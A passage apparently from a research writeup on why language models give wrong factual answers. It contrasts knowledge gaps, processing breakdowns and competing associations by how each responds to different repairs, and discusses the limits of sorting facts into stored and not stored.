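| Knowledge gap | The answer stays wrong | The answer stays wrong, though it may change | The model says it doesn't know |
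| Flow breakdown | The right answer returns | The answer stays wrong, though it may change | The model says it doesn't know |
| Wrong association that beats a stored fact | The answer stays wrong, since the link was not weak | The right answer returns | The model says it doesn't know |

The last column is the same in every row, so only the first two repairs can separate the causes. Real errors may have more than one cause. For example, a mild breakdown might matter only when there is a strong rival, and then either of the first two repairs could restore the right answer.

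The initial sorting will never be perfect, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in more than a hundred attempts. So a few corrections among the facts with no sign of storage would not refute the knowledge-gap account. These corrections should become rarer as the tests for storage become more thorough. If they don't, either the tests are missing stored facts or the repair is adding information the model never stored.
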